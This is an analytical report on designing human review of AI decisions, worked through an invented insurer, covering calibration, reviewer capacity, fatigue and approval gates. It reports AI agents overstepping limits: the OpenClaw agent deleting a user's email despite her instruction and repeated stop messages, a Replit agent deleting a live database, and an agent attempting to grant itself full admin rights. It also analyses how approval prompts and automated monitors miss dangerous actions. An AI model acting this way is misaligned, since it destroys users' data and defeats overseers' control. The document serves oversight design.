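Rescaling an AI system's scores can improve their calibration, but it doesn't change their order. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex to match the outcomes, the expected calibration error fell from 42 points to one. But given a good solution and a bad one, the estimates still ranked the good one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A system that gave every claim the average error rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help reviewers choose which claims to check.

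A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to stated confidence. Using that signal requires access to the model's internals, which an insurer that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

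### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows how well a score separates right decisions from wrong ones. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the AI system settles alone, and *risk* is the error rate among those cases. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, explain that high coverage and low risk compete, because a system can become more accurate by settling only the easiest cases.

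To draw the curve, the insurer sorts its checked claims by confidence and calculates the error rate at each possible cut-off. The 2,000 invented claims give three points on it:

| Claims that the AI system settles alone | Coverage | Error rate among them | Reviews a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 98% or more | 75% | 3.0% | 2,500 |
| Confidence of 90% or more | 95% | 4.5% | 500 |
| All claims | 100% | 6.0% | 0 |

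Confidence helps choose which claims to review here because the error rate varies with the cut-off. If the rate were 6% at every cut-off, choosing claims by confidence would be no better than choosing them at random. However, 2,500 reviews a month are more than three people can do.

The curve isn't enough to set the threshold, because a wrong £100 refusal and a wrong £4,000 refusal each count as one error on it. A better ranking of errors doesn't always save money, either. Yu and colleagues built a separate model to estimate the chance of error, and it ranked errors slightly better than the software's own confidence did. But the rule that used this model cost the equivalent of 0.567 reviews a day, against 0.416 for a rule based on confidence, and sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%.

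Yu and colleagues also tried the software without a reviewer, adjusted to predict "too warm" more readily. The cost was 0.596, only slightly higher than for the rule with the separate model. The insurer should make the same comparison before it adds reviews, since changing a setting might prevent many of the same errors at no cost.

### Learning to defer

A confidence score describes only the AI system, but a review helps most where the reviewer would do better than the system. In *learning to defer*, a model learns when to hand over from past cases, using the right answers and the decisions of both the machine and the human expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* traces the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). According to *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), one natural way to define the cost of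 a handover is a fixed amount plus a penalty whenever the expert is wrong.

At the insurer, such a model might learn that reviewers are much better than the AI system at judging blurred photographs but no better at interpreting policy exclusions, and so send them the photographs. But training it would require many claims with both a human decision and a known right answer, and it could go out of date when one of the three reviewers left. A simpler approach is to measure the catch rate for each type of claim and put those figures into the formula.

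Deferral is also limited because either the machine or the person decides alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the machine knows a patient's vital signs, the doctor knows the patient's oral history, and the diagnosis depends on both. If each piece of information has two equally likely values, the machine and the doctor are each right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them guarantees the right answer. Someone with both pieces would always be right. An insurer's reviewer should therefore see what the AI system found in the policy and the photographs, even though this creates some risk of automation bias.

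### Cases that need a review whatever the formula gives

Some harms, such as a family's month without a home, are hard to value in money, but the insurer doesn't need an exact figure. If the chance of error is 1%, an £8 review is worthwhile for any loss above £1,000. If it is 0.1%, the loss has to exceed £10,000. Few people would value a wrongful month of homelessness at less than £1,000, and many would put it above £10,000. The insurer can therefore require a review of every refusal that leaves a family without a home, and a review before a contractor scraps anything irreplaceable.

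Putting an invented number into the formula would only hide this choice. Turan counted letting a catastrophic action through as 50 times as bad as a needless escalation. With that ratio, the best-scoring policy on the 125 coding actions was to escalate almost everything. Turan acknowledges that the ratio was a choice and that a less extreme one would have changed the result.

Review should also be mandatory when a person has a right to it, whether or not it would save money. Suppose a customer uses the right to human intervention under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* to challenge a £30 refusal that has a 1% chance of being wrong. The insurer has to provide the review, even though the formula puts the expected loss it would prevent at 24p. A review also lets the customer explain what happened and hear the reasons from a person, which has some value even if the refusal was correct. The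 insurer can fairly consider cost when deciding how many reviews to offer beyond those the law requires.

Differences in error rates between groups are usually a reason to estimate p separately for each group. Suppose the system is wrong on 30 of 1,000 claims, each with £200 at stake. The average of 3% is below the 5% threshold, so the insurer reviews none of them. But 100 of the claims were in a foreign language, and the system got 12 of those wrong. At 12%, each review of these claims would prevent £19.20 of expected loss. Once the insurer has measured this error rate, the formula requires it to review them. Until it has measured a group's error rate, it should review that group's claims if it has good reason to worry about them.

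Even with a separate estimate, the formula still favours expensive claims. It justifies reviewing a £4,000 refusal at one-twentieth of the error rate required for a £200 refusal, so customers with valuable possessions get more protection than those with few. The insurer can allow for this by giving more weight to losses that cause hardship, such as the broken lock for the customer with no savings.

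The formula is least reliable for new kinds of cases, because nobody has a good estimate of p for them. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for cases that are hard to tell apart, from *novelty rejection*, for cases unlike anything in the training data. Confidence scores can help with ambiguous cases, but they often stay high on unfamiliar ones.

Yu and colleagues saw this when they applied their software to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days. The rule based on the software's confidence sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days to review. They had also built a check that compares each day's measurements with the training data and sets the estimated chance of error to at least 50% if the day looks unfamiliar. The check flagged every day at all ten stations, so every day went to review. Reviewing every day was the cheapest policy at eight of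 the ten, assuming a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews.

At the insurer, a 50% chance of error would justify reviewing any claim with more than £20 at stake, which in practice is every claim. A check like this can't detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same. For example, if the insurer rewrites a policy clause, the right answers will change even though the claims look the same as before. Claims that depend on the new clause should therefore also go to a person at first.

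Mandatory review of a new kind of claim can end when the insurer has enough evidence that p is below the threshold. For the £600 home battery claim, the threshold is about 1.7%, so the insurer would need about 180 checked claims without an error. The earlier criterion of 20 past claims is far too low, since 20 correct decisions in a row could still occur with an error rate of nearly 15%. If five battery claims arrive each month, collecting 180 would take three years. But reviewing all five takes only an hour a month, so the insurer can keep reviewing them all.

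## How many cases people can review well

The threshold formula applies to one claim at a time and doesn't account for how many reviews people have time to do. If 4,000 claims a month pass its test, it calls for 4,000 reviews.

The invented insurer's three reviewers each have 360 minutes a day, or 1,080 minutes in total. A careful review takes 12 minutes, so together they can do 90 a day and 1,800 in a month of 20 working days, which is 18% of the 10,000 claims.

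The insurer shouldn't plan to use all of this capacity. If it plans for 80%, it has 1,440 reviews a month to allocate:

| Purpose | Reviews a month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated claims | 1,090 | 218 |
| Random checks of other claims | 300 | 60 |
| Planted errors | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 1,440 | 288 |

The thresholds depend on the error rates and catch rates that the random checks and planted errors provide. A busy manager will still want to cut this work first, because it takes almost a quarter of the hours. Even with this plan, 8,610 claims a month go out without anyone looking at them.

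The calculation depends on the 12-minute figure. The insurer should get it by timing reviewers who open the file and read it, because an average from its logs may reflect reviews that are already rushed.

### Why reviewers need free time

Claims don't arrive neatly every 12 minutes, and some reviews take much longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer handles claims that arrive at random, and review times vary widely around the average. If *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up, the average wait before a review begins is

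12 minutes × u ÷ (1 − u)

When the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 12 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 48 minutes. At 95%, it is 12 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 228 minutes. The reviewer does only about a fifth more work, but the wait is almost five times as long because the reviewer has so little free time to catch up after a busy hour.

| Share of time in use | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, three reviewers with a shared queue |
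|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 90% | 108 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 95% | 228 minutes | 73 minutes |

Sharing a queue helps because no reviewer sits idle while a colleague has a line of claims. The last column uses Erlang C, a standard formula for queues with several servers. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses the same formula and concludes that an organisation can't set its escalation criteria separately from its staffing.

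When reviewers are in use 100% of the time, the model has no stable average and the queue keeps growing. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the condition for avoiding this: the number of arriving cases multiplied by the share escalated must be less than the number of reviewers multiplied by the reviews each can do. The insurer gets 500 claims a day and its three reviewers can each do 30 reviews, so the share must stay below 90 ÷ 500, or 18%. Random checks and planted errors count towards that share too.

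Most customers wouldn't notice a wait of one hour or even four. The greater danger of planning to use 95% of reviewers' time is that a small error in any of the numbers can make the plan fail. If a review takes 13 minutes instead of 12, the work needs 103% of their time and the backlog never clears. If the plan uses 80% of their time, the same error raises that only to 87%.

Absence has a similar effect. Suppose one reviewer is ill for a week, which leaves capacity for 60 reviews a day. With 72 reviews due each day, the other two reviewers end the week 60 behind, and the full team clears the backlog in four working days. If the workload had been planned at 95% of the full team's capacity, they would end the week about 128 behind and need almost six weeks to catch up.

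### When the number of claims doubles

If the number of claims doubles, an AI system can often handle the increase immediately, while the insurer needs months to hire and train a reviewer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

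If the insurer's claims double and the rule stays the same, escalated claims rise from 1,090 to 2,180 a month. Random checks and planted errors bring the total to 2,530 reviews, 730 more than the reviewers can do at 12 minutes each. To finish them all, the reviewers would have to use all 21,600 of their available minutes and spend only about 8.5 minutes on each review. The insurer could still truthfully say that a person reviews every escalated claim.

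Shorter reviews can catch more problems overall, because reviewers get through more cases. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a short description stopped a smaller share of unsafe requests than those with the best display, but decided about twice as fast. Over an hour, the faster group would have stopped about 50 unsafe requests and the slower group about 41. This is partly because half of the requests were unsafe, so each extra decision was likely to be worth making.

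How many claims the insurer should review depends on how well its criteria find errors. Suppose it can do 1,090 careful reviews that catch 80% of errors, or 2,180 reviews half as long that catch 50%. If the 1,090 riskiest claims contain 200 errors and the next 1,090 contain 60, the careful reviews catch 160 errors and the quick ones catch 130. If the errors are spread evenly, with 130 in each half, the careful reviews catch 104 and the quick ones still catch 130. Careful reviews are therefore better only if the insurer can tell which claims are risky. In either case, a review has to be long enough for the reviewer to open the photographs and the policy, or it becomes nominal oversight.

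Reviewers who are short of time don't always choose well which cases to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Nobody told them to read every answer, but many tried to, and found it ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline grades or looked for the AI's typical mistakes. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests that organisations should tell reviewers what to skip.

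### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The best-known danger of a high review load is *alert fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to warnings after many false alarms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tested something close to this with Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with an automated check, called auto mode, for many customers.

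Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind this decision. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The dangerous command was in effect a planted error, so the share of testers who refused it is a catch rate.

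| Result | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tester stopped it | 143 | 13.6% |
| The automated check stopped it | 937 | 89.0% |
| Only the automated check stopped it | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the tester stopped it | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither stopped it | 110 | 10.4% |

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as they reviewed more requests, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check's catch rate stayed the same throughout.

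The fall from 17% to 5% fits alert fatigue, although testers who got through more than 50 requests may have differed from the others, for instance by working faster. But the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even at the start, which fatigue can't explain and shorter sessions alone wouldn't fix.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to other reviewers. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the article promotes the extra work customers get done with auto mode. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. Developers would probably look more carefully if their own work were at risk, while the automated check applies the same test wherever it runs.

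Anthropic also reports data from real use, which avoids this problem. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic didn't randomly assign users to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

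The automated check is not a complete substitute for people either. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a harder test in which the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic concedes in the post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

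### Too many reviews, or the wrong thing to review?

Two more figures from Anthropic suggest another explanation for the low catch rate. Users approve 97% of requests to take a single step, such as running a command, but reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks.

Neither figure measures how many bad cases reviewers catch. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and a developer might reject a plan only because they prefer another design. Still, people can hardly reject two plans in five without reading them. A plan comes up once and describes what the agent intends to do in the terms the developer used to set the task, whereas a command is one of dozens of small steps, and the developer has to work out what it will do.

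The same could happen at the insurer. If its agent asked a reviewer to approve opening a photograph, looking up a clause and drafting a letter, she would soon approve all three without checking them. If it asked her only whether to refuse £700 for a storm-damaged fence, and showed the photographs and the clause beside the question, she would be making a decision that claims handlers know how to make. The hotline staff in Allegheny County, who resisted many wrong risk scores, also judged whole cases rather than single steps.

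People did far better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped these seven 59.6% of the time. Each approval request had a plain description of what would happen, including any amount or recipient.

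The plain wording may have helped, but the experiment was also easier than Anthropic's test. The participants made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command in a whole session.

Yan's other two groups show that asking people less often doesn't automatically make them more careful. For 44 participants, a language model let eight of the harmless actions through and sent them the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They stopped an average of 53.9% of those seven, so fewer requests didn't visibly help. Another 35 participants wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, this group stopped only about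 40% of such actions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel safer, though Yan didn't test this.

Developers' own accounts fit both explanations. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The true shares could be higher, since people may not like to admit carelessness. But many already ration their attention, with 76.6% saying they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. About half (52.3%) said they review a larger unit, checking the agent's work after it has finished.

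Software can support this by holding an agent's changes until the end. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. In 11 further tasks where commands had hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to review. The user could still miss the damage in that review, and reviewing changes at the end can't undo the leak of a password. The insurer could hold a day's payments in the same way, but it couldn't take back an email that the agent had already sent to a builder.

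Reviewing a larger unit also leaves gaps, because an agent can depart from a plan after a person has approved it. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone asked for permission to read billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The automated check stopped it. For this kind of work, it is sensible for software to check the individual steps and for people to judge the plan or the result.

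Anthropic's data are therefore evidence against asking people to approve a long series of small technical steps. They are much weaker evidence about a claims handler who gets 24 whole claims a day and has 12 minutes for each, so the insurer has to measure that handler's catch rate itself.

### Models of tired reviewers

If reviewers get worse as they do more reviews, escalating more cases could let more errors through. Turan simulated this with the 125 coding actions on which his three AI personas had disagreed. His simulated reviewer is perfect up to a capacity of C reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

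reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C)

With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches everything up to the 50th review, 80% at the 60th, and 20% from the 90th onwards. Turan then varied the share of actions that the software escalated.

| Capacity (C) | Escalation rate with the fewest dangerous actions let through | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
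|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every level of reviewer capacity, escalating all actions was worse than escalating about two-thirds or three-quarters of them. Escalating fewer let too many dangerous actions through without review, while escalating more exhausted the reviewer, who then approved too many dangerous actions.

Turan says the result follows from the fatigue curve, which he assumed rather than measured in real people. The curve also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when they were fresh. The simulation shows that more review can be harmful if people tire in this way, but an insurer can't use it to find its best escalation rate.

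The order of the cases also matters. Under Turan's formula, if a reviewer always takes the riskiest action first, a longer list never causes them to let more errors through. An extra case at the end can't affect the review of earlier cases, and the reviewer still has at least a 20% chance of catching an error in it. Real reviewers might hurry from the start if they see that the list is long. Even so, the insurer can reduce the harm from fatigue by putting the most serious claims at the top of the morning's queue.

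Some deferral methods account for fatigue when choosing whether a human or the machine decides a case. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that considers how many cases a human expert has already handled before sending another. The simulated experts improve during a short warm-up and then decline. One expert's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, then eventually falls to 50%. In image-classification tests where the machine handled the same share of cases, the system was more accurate than methods that assume human accuracy stays constant.

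Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when the typical workload was 50. A single case can't establish how quickly radiologists tire, and the experts in the tests were simulated. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models the congestion that escalation causes, assumes that the quality of human review is perfect and constant, and leaves fatigue for future research.

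Applying such a system to claims would also be unfair to customers, because it would let the AI decide a difficult claim at four in the afternoon that a person would have reviewed at ten in the morning. Since the simulated experts recover fully overnight, it would be better to hold the difficult claim until the next day.

### Rationing reviews

When the rule requires more reviews than people can do well, the insurer can do only the most valuable ones, add reviewers or slow the system down. If it does none of these, the reviewers will rush.

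Mandatory reviews come first, such as reviews of refusals that leave a family without a home and reviews that customers have a legal right to request. The insurer can rank the rest by avoidable loss, which is the expected loss that a review would prevent (p × d × L in the threshold formula).

If reviews differ in length, the insurer should rank claims by avoidable loss per minute of review. A storm claim with forty photographs might have an avoidable loss of £100 but take 30 minutes to review. In the same time, a reviewer could do two and a half ordinary reviews of claims with an avoidable loss of £64 each, which would prevent £160 of expected loss.

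It also matters who does each review. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) develops a method for assigning fraud cases to several experts when each can review only a limited number. Suppose that one of the insurer's reviewers catches 90% of errors in photographs and 80% of errors about policy wording, while a colleague catches 80% and 40%. The first reviewer is better at both, but she should take the policy questions and her colleague should take the photographs. If there is one error of each kind, they catch 1.6 errors on average this way, compared with 1.3 if they swap.

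After ranking the claims, the insurer raises the threshold until the remaining reviews fit the time available. If claims have doubled and 2,180 meet the criteria, it can keep the 1,090 with the highest priority. Suppose the lowest-ranked of these has an avoidable loss of £20. A minute of review time is now worth more than the reviewer's wage, because reviewing one claim means skipping another. The threshold for a £200 loss therefore rises from 5% to 12.5%. *Queue & AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model of an office where people check AI drafts. As congestion makes reviewers' time more costly, the best threshold rises and more drafts go out unchecked.

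The insurer should raise the threshold openly and record the date, who approved the change and how much harm it expects to result. If the 1,090 reviews it gives up each month would have prevented an average of £15 of harm each, the new threshold costs £16,350 a month in uncorrected errors. Rushed reviews also cause harm, but no document records it and no manager has to approve it. Software can adjust the threshold automatically. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* describes a system that tunes its own settings to keep escalations within a review budget. An insurer using such a system would still need a limit above which a manager must approve any increase, or the threshold could rise for months without anyone deciding that it should.

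The insurer can also use the estimate to decide whether to hire a fourth reviewer. She would cost £4,800 a month for 120 hours at £40. If she spent 80% of that time reviewing, she would do 480 reviews at £10 each, compared with £8 if she reviewed all the time. If each review prevented an average loss of £15, she would save £7,200 a month, which is £2,400 more than she cost. To do all 2,530 reviews carefully and keep a fifth of reviewers' time free, the insurer would need between five and six reviewers.

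Hiring is too slow to help in a storm, so the remaining choice is to let claims wait. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on the time an institution spends on review in each period. The cap protects reviewers however many cases arrive, but the backlog stays bounded only if the institution also limits how many cases enter the queue. The insurer can't turn away customers with flooded houses. If its claims double for one month, it ends the month 730 reviews behind. Once claims return to normal, its spare capacity of 360 reviews a month will clear the backlog in about two months. If the increase is permanent, the backlog passes a full month's work in the third month and keeps growing.

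Waiting is safe only if the delay does little harm. According to *SARC*, escalation is too slow when the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still easily undo the action. The organisation must then add people, escalate less, block that type of action or treat the action as denied. At an insurer, "denied" would have to mean that the AI system may not send the refusal or release the payment. If it meant that the customer's claim is refused, every long queue would produce refusals that nobody had reviewed.

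## Writing the rule: who decides, by when, and what happens otherwise

The written rule should specify how long a claim may wait for a reviewer and what happens when that time is up. Otherwise the insurer won't know what happens to overdue claims until its reviewers fall behind. A complete review rule has ten parts. The rule "A human reviews only important cases" includes only two of them, the criterion ("important") and the reviewer ("a human"), and both are vague.

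| Part of the rule | What can go wrong without it (invented examples) |
|---|---|
| The decisions it covers | The AI system starts offering customers a smaller sum to settle, and nobody reviews the offers because the rule mentions only payments and refusals |
| Criteria and thresholds | Two employees send different claims to review |
| The reviewer's role and competence | A call-centre trainee covers the queue in August and can't tell whether a policy exclusion applies |
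| What the reviewer sees | The reviewer agrees with the AI system because its answer is the only thing on her screen |
| What the reviewer may do | She finds a wrong refusal but can only add a comment, and the letter goes out anyway |
| The time limit | A family without a home waits behind forty stolen bicycles |
| The default if nobody answers | Refusals go out over a holiday weekend because the queue software releases anything that is late |
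| Who may grant exceptions | After a storm, a team leader tells staff to skip fence claims, and nobody knows whether he may do that |
| The record | A customer complains, and the insurer can't show whether anyone opened the file |
| Who may change the rule | Whoever is behind on the queue raises the threshold |

If a rule leaves out one part, another can become useless. A reviewer's full power to overturn refusals doesn't help the customer if the software sends the refusal letter before the reviewer gets to the claim.

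### When nobody answers

If a deadline passes without an answer, the software can hold the claim, release the AI system's decision, or refuse the claim. The best choice depends on the claim. Suppose a family can't live in its flooded house, and the AI system has decided to refuse £3,000 for temporary accommodation. The system has also decided, with 85% confidence, to pay another customer £400 for a stolen bicycle.

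| Default | Urgent claim: accommodation, AI system refuses | Routine claim: bicycle, AI system pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The family has to find and pay for a place to stay until a reviewer is free | The customer waits a few more days |
| Release | The refusal goes out unchecked | The customer gets £400, which may be slightly too much |
| Refuse | The refusal goes out unchecked | The customer gets nothing, although the AI system found the claim valid |

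Refusing is a bad default for both claims because it leaves the customer with a loss that the policy may cover. This default may seem natural to a software engineer because blocking a computer command usually leaves everything as it was.

Releasing the bicycle decision without review is fine. In the insurer's calibration test, 35% of decisions with less than 90% confidence were wrong. If a wrong bicycle payment is £40 too high on average, the expected loss is £14, and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would have prevented about £11 of it. Yan suggests a similar default for AI agents, in which a reversible action could go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels it, and the user could still undo it afterwards.

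For the family, neither holding nor releasing is acceptable. The insurer could pass the claim to a duty manager after four hours, then pay for a hotel if the manager doesn't answer either. If this happened five times a month and the insurer paid up to £400 each time, the hotels would cost at most £2,000 a month, even if every refusal turned out to be correct.

Releasing late decisions automatically can hide a shortage of reviewers, because the queue stays short even on days when reviewers check very little. If late claims stayed on hold, the backlog would grow and a manager would have to explain it. The insurer should therefore count every release. It should never release a refusal this way, because a refusal that no person has examined is a solely automated decision.

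### Why "ask" postpones the decision

A rule can have all ten parts and still leave the real decision for later. This happened in Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant, in which seven of the 18 actions went beyond the user's request. The 35 participants who wrote their own rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. After statistical adjustment, the share of these excessive actions that they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action separately (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

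The rules themselves caused few of the excessive actions in this group. The assistant carried out 148, of which only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked them. Most of their rules were set to "ask", and 16 of the 35 participants had chosen that setting for all four types of action.

An "ask" rule doesn't block anything, though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never". The person still has to decide later, when a specific and often reasonable-sounding request is on the screen. Of the 23 people whose rules led the assistant to ask before it read their private messages, 17 said yes. In the group that was asked to approve every action, only 12 of 34 said yes to this one.

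This comparison is not quite fair, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so were not asked. But their exclusion doesn't explain the whole difference. Among everyone who wrote rules, including those who chose "never" or "allow", the assistant read private messages for 19 of 35 (54%), compared with 35% in the other group.

The result has other limitations. After random assignment ended, Yan recruited some participants for the rule-writing group only, though the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those recruited earlier. The experiment covered one scripted day with nothing at stake. It also compared whole designs, so it can't show why people who had written rules approved more.

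Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so an insurer shouldn't judge its rule by whether reviewers feel in charge. The rules didn't clearly save time either. They cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but when Yan included the time spent writing the rules, the total time was 129 seconds compared with 142, a difference that could be due to chance.

"Never" is better than "ask" when the agent never needs to take a type of action. In the experiment, both actions that used private information were excessive. If all 35 participants had chosen "never" for private information, they would have blocked 36 more excessive actions, raising the share blocked from 40% to 54%, without losing anything they had asked for. The participants couldn't have known this when they wrote their rules, but an organisation often does know what its system needs. The insurer's system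 never has to email a customer's medical letter to a builder, so the insurer should forbid such emails instead of having someone review them.

"Allow" is better when a mistake would cost less than the review or be easy to undo. The insurer should use "ask" only when the right answer depends on facts that nobody can know in advance. For example, whether to refuse a family's accommodation claim depends on the photographs and the policy.

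Many types of action are too broad for a single rule. In Yan's experiment, spending, sending and deleting each included actions that the user needed as well as excessive ones. Yan proposes narrower rules, such as allowing messages to recipients the user has repeatedly approved and asking about new recipients. However, Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. If an insurance reviewer confirms fifty refusals in a row under the same policy clause, the AI system may be good at applying that clause, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. The insurer should test the reviewer with planted errors before it stops reviewing refusals under that clause.

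### Telling an agent to wait and making it wait

An instruction to ask first works only if something makes the AI system ask. Yan opens with the case of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, who used an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. In posts from 23 February 2026 that Willison reproduces, Yue says she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway.

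A screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. It kept running commands to delete old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. The method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. Her explanation doesn't account for why the agent also ignored three new messages telling it to stop. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she called moving from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake".

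An instruction is text that the agent has to remember, interpret and follow. A *technical gate* is separate software that won't carry out an action until a person approves it, so it still works if the agent forgets the instruction. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 14 let users set policies for the agent. When such a policy is written in ordinary language, the agent enforces it on itself, which Wang and colleagues consider no better than asking it to promise to behave. If a rule instead limits the agent to reading files in one folder, software can check every attempt.

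OpenClaw had a gate before the incident. Its documentation page *Exec approvals* (2026), dated 20 January, describes a safeguard that lets a command run only if the agent's policy, a list of permitted commands and any required user approval all allow it. If the gate needs an approval and can't reach the user, it blocks the command by default. Another version of *Exec approvals* lists three settings: never ask, ask only about commands that aren't on the permitted list, and always ask. Yue doesn't mention in these posts how she had set the gate.

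A gate works only if it is configured correctly. If a user gives an agent access to an entire email program, the agent may be able to delete messages as freely as it searches them. Wang and colleagues cite an incident in July 2025 in which an agent made by Replit, a software company, deleted a live database because its configuration gave it write access to live data during development work. An organisation also cannot assume that a language model will turn its written policy into a complete set of technical checks. Wang and colleagues report that one tool for doing this, AgentSpec, missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints.

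An approval step also depends on the person who reviews the requests. In Yan's experiment, even the people who had to decide on every action separately approved about 40% of the excessive requests. Yue wanted only suggestions, so she could have avoided this problem by giving the agent permission to read her inbox but not to delete from it.

At the insurer, the letter software needs a gate, as the payment software does, so that no refusal on the review list goes out until a reviewer releases it. The reviewers' stop button should also work through these two programs. Yue's messages failed partly because they went to the agent she was trying to stop.

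### A threshold and a power to override in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows how a rule with a numerical threshold can work over several years. The tool uses county records to estimate the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, and turns the estimate into a risk score from 1 to 20. Child welfare hotline staff in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow the score when a technical fault had made it wrong.

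Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes two defaults. If the score is at least 18 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it preselects no investigation. In both cases the screen shows "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of a number. Intake supervisors can override either default and regularly do. In all other cases, staff see the score and decide for themselves.

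According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a screener needs a supervisor's approval to override "high risk" but not to override "low risk". This makes sense if the county most fears missing an abused child. But an unnecessary investigation also harms a family, and two people must disagree with the software to correct a wrong high score. The department acknowledges that some screeners told researchers they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

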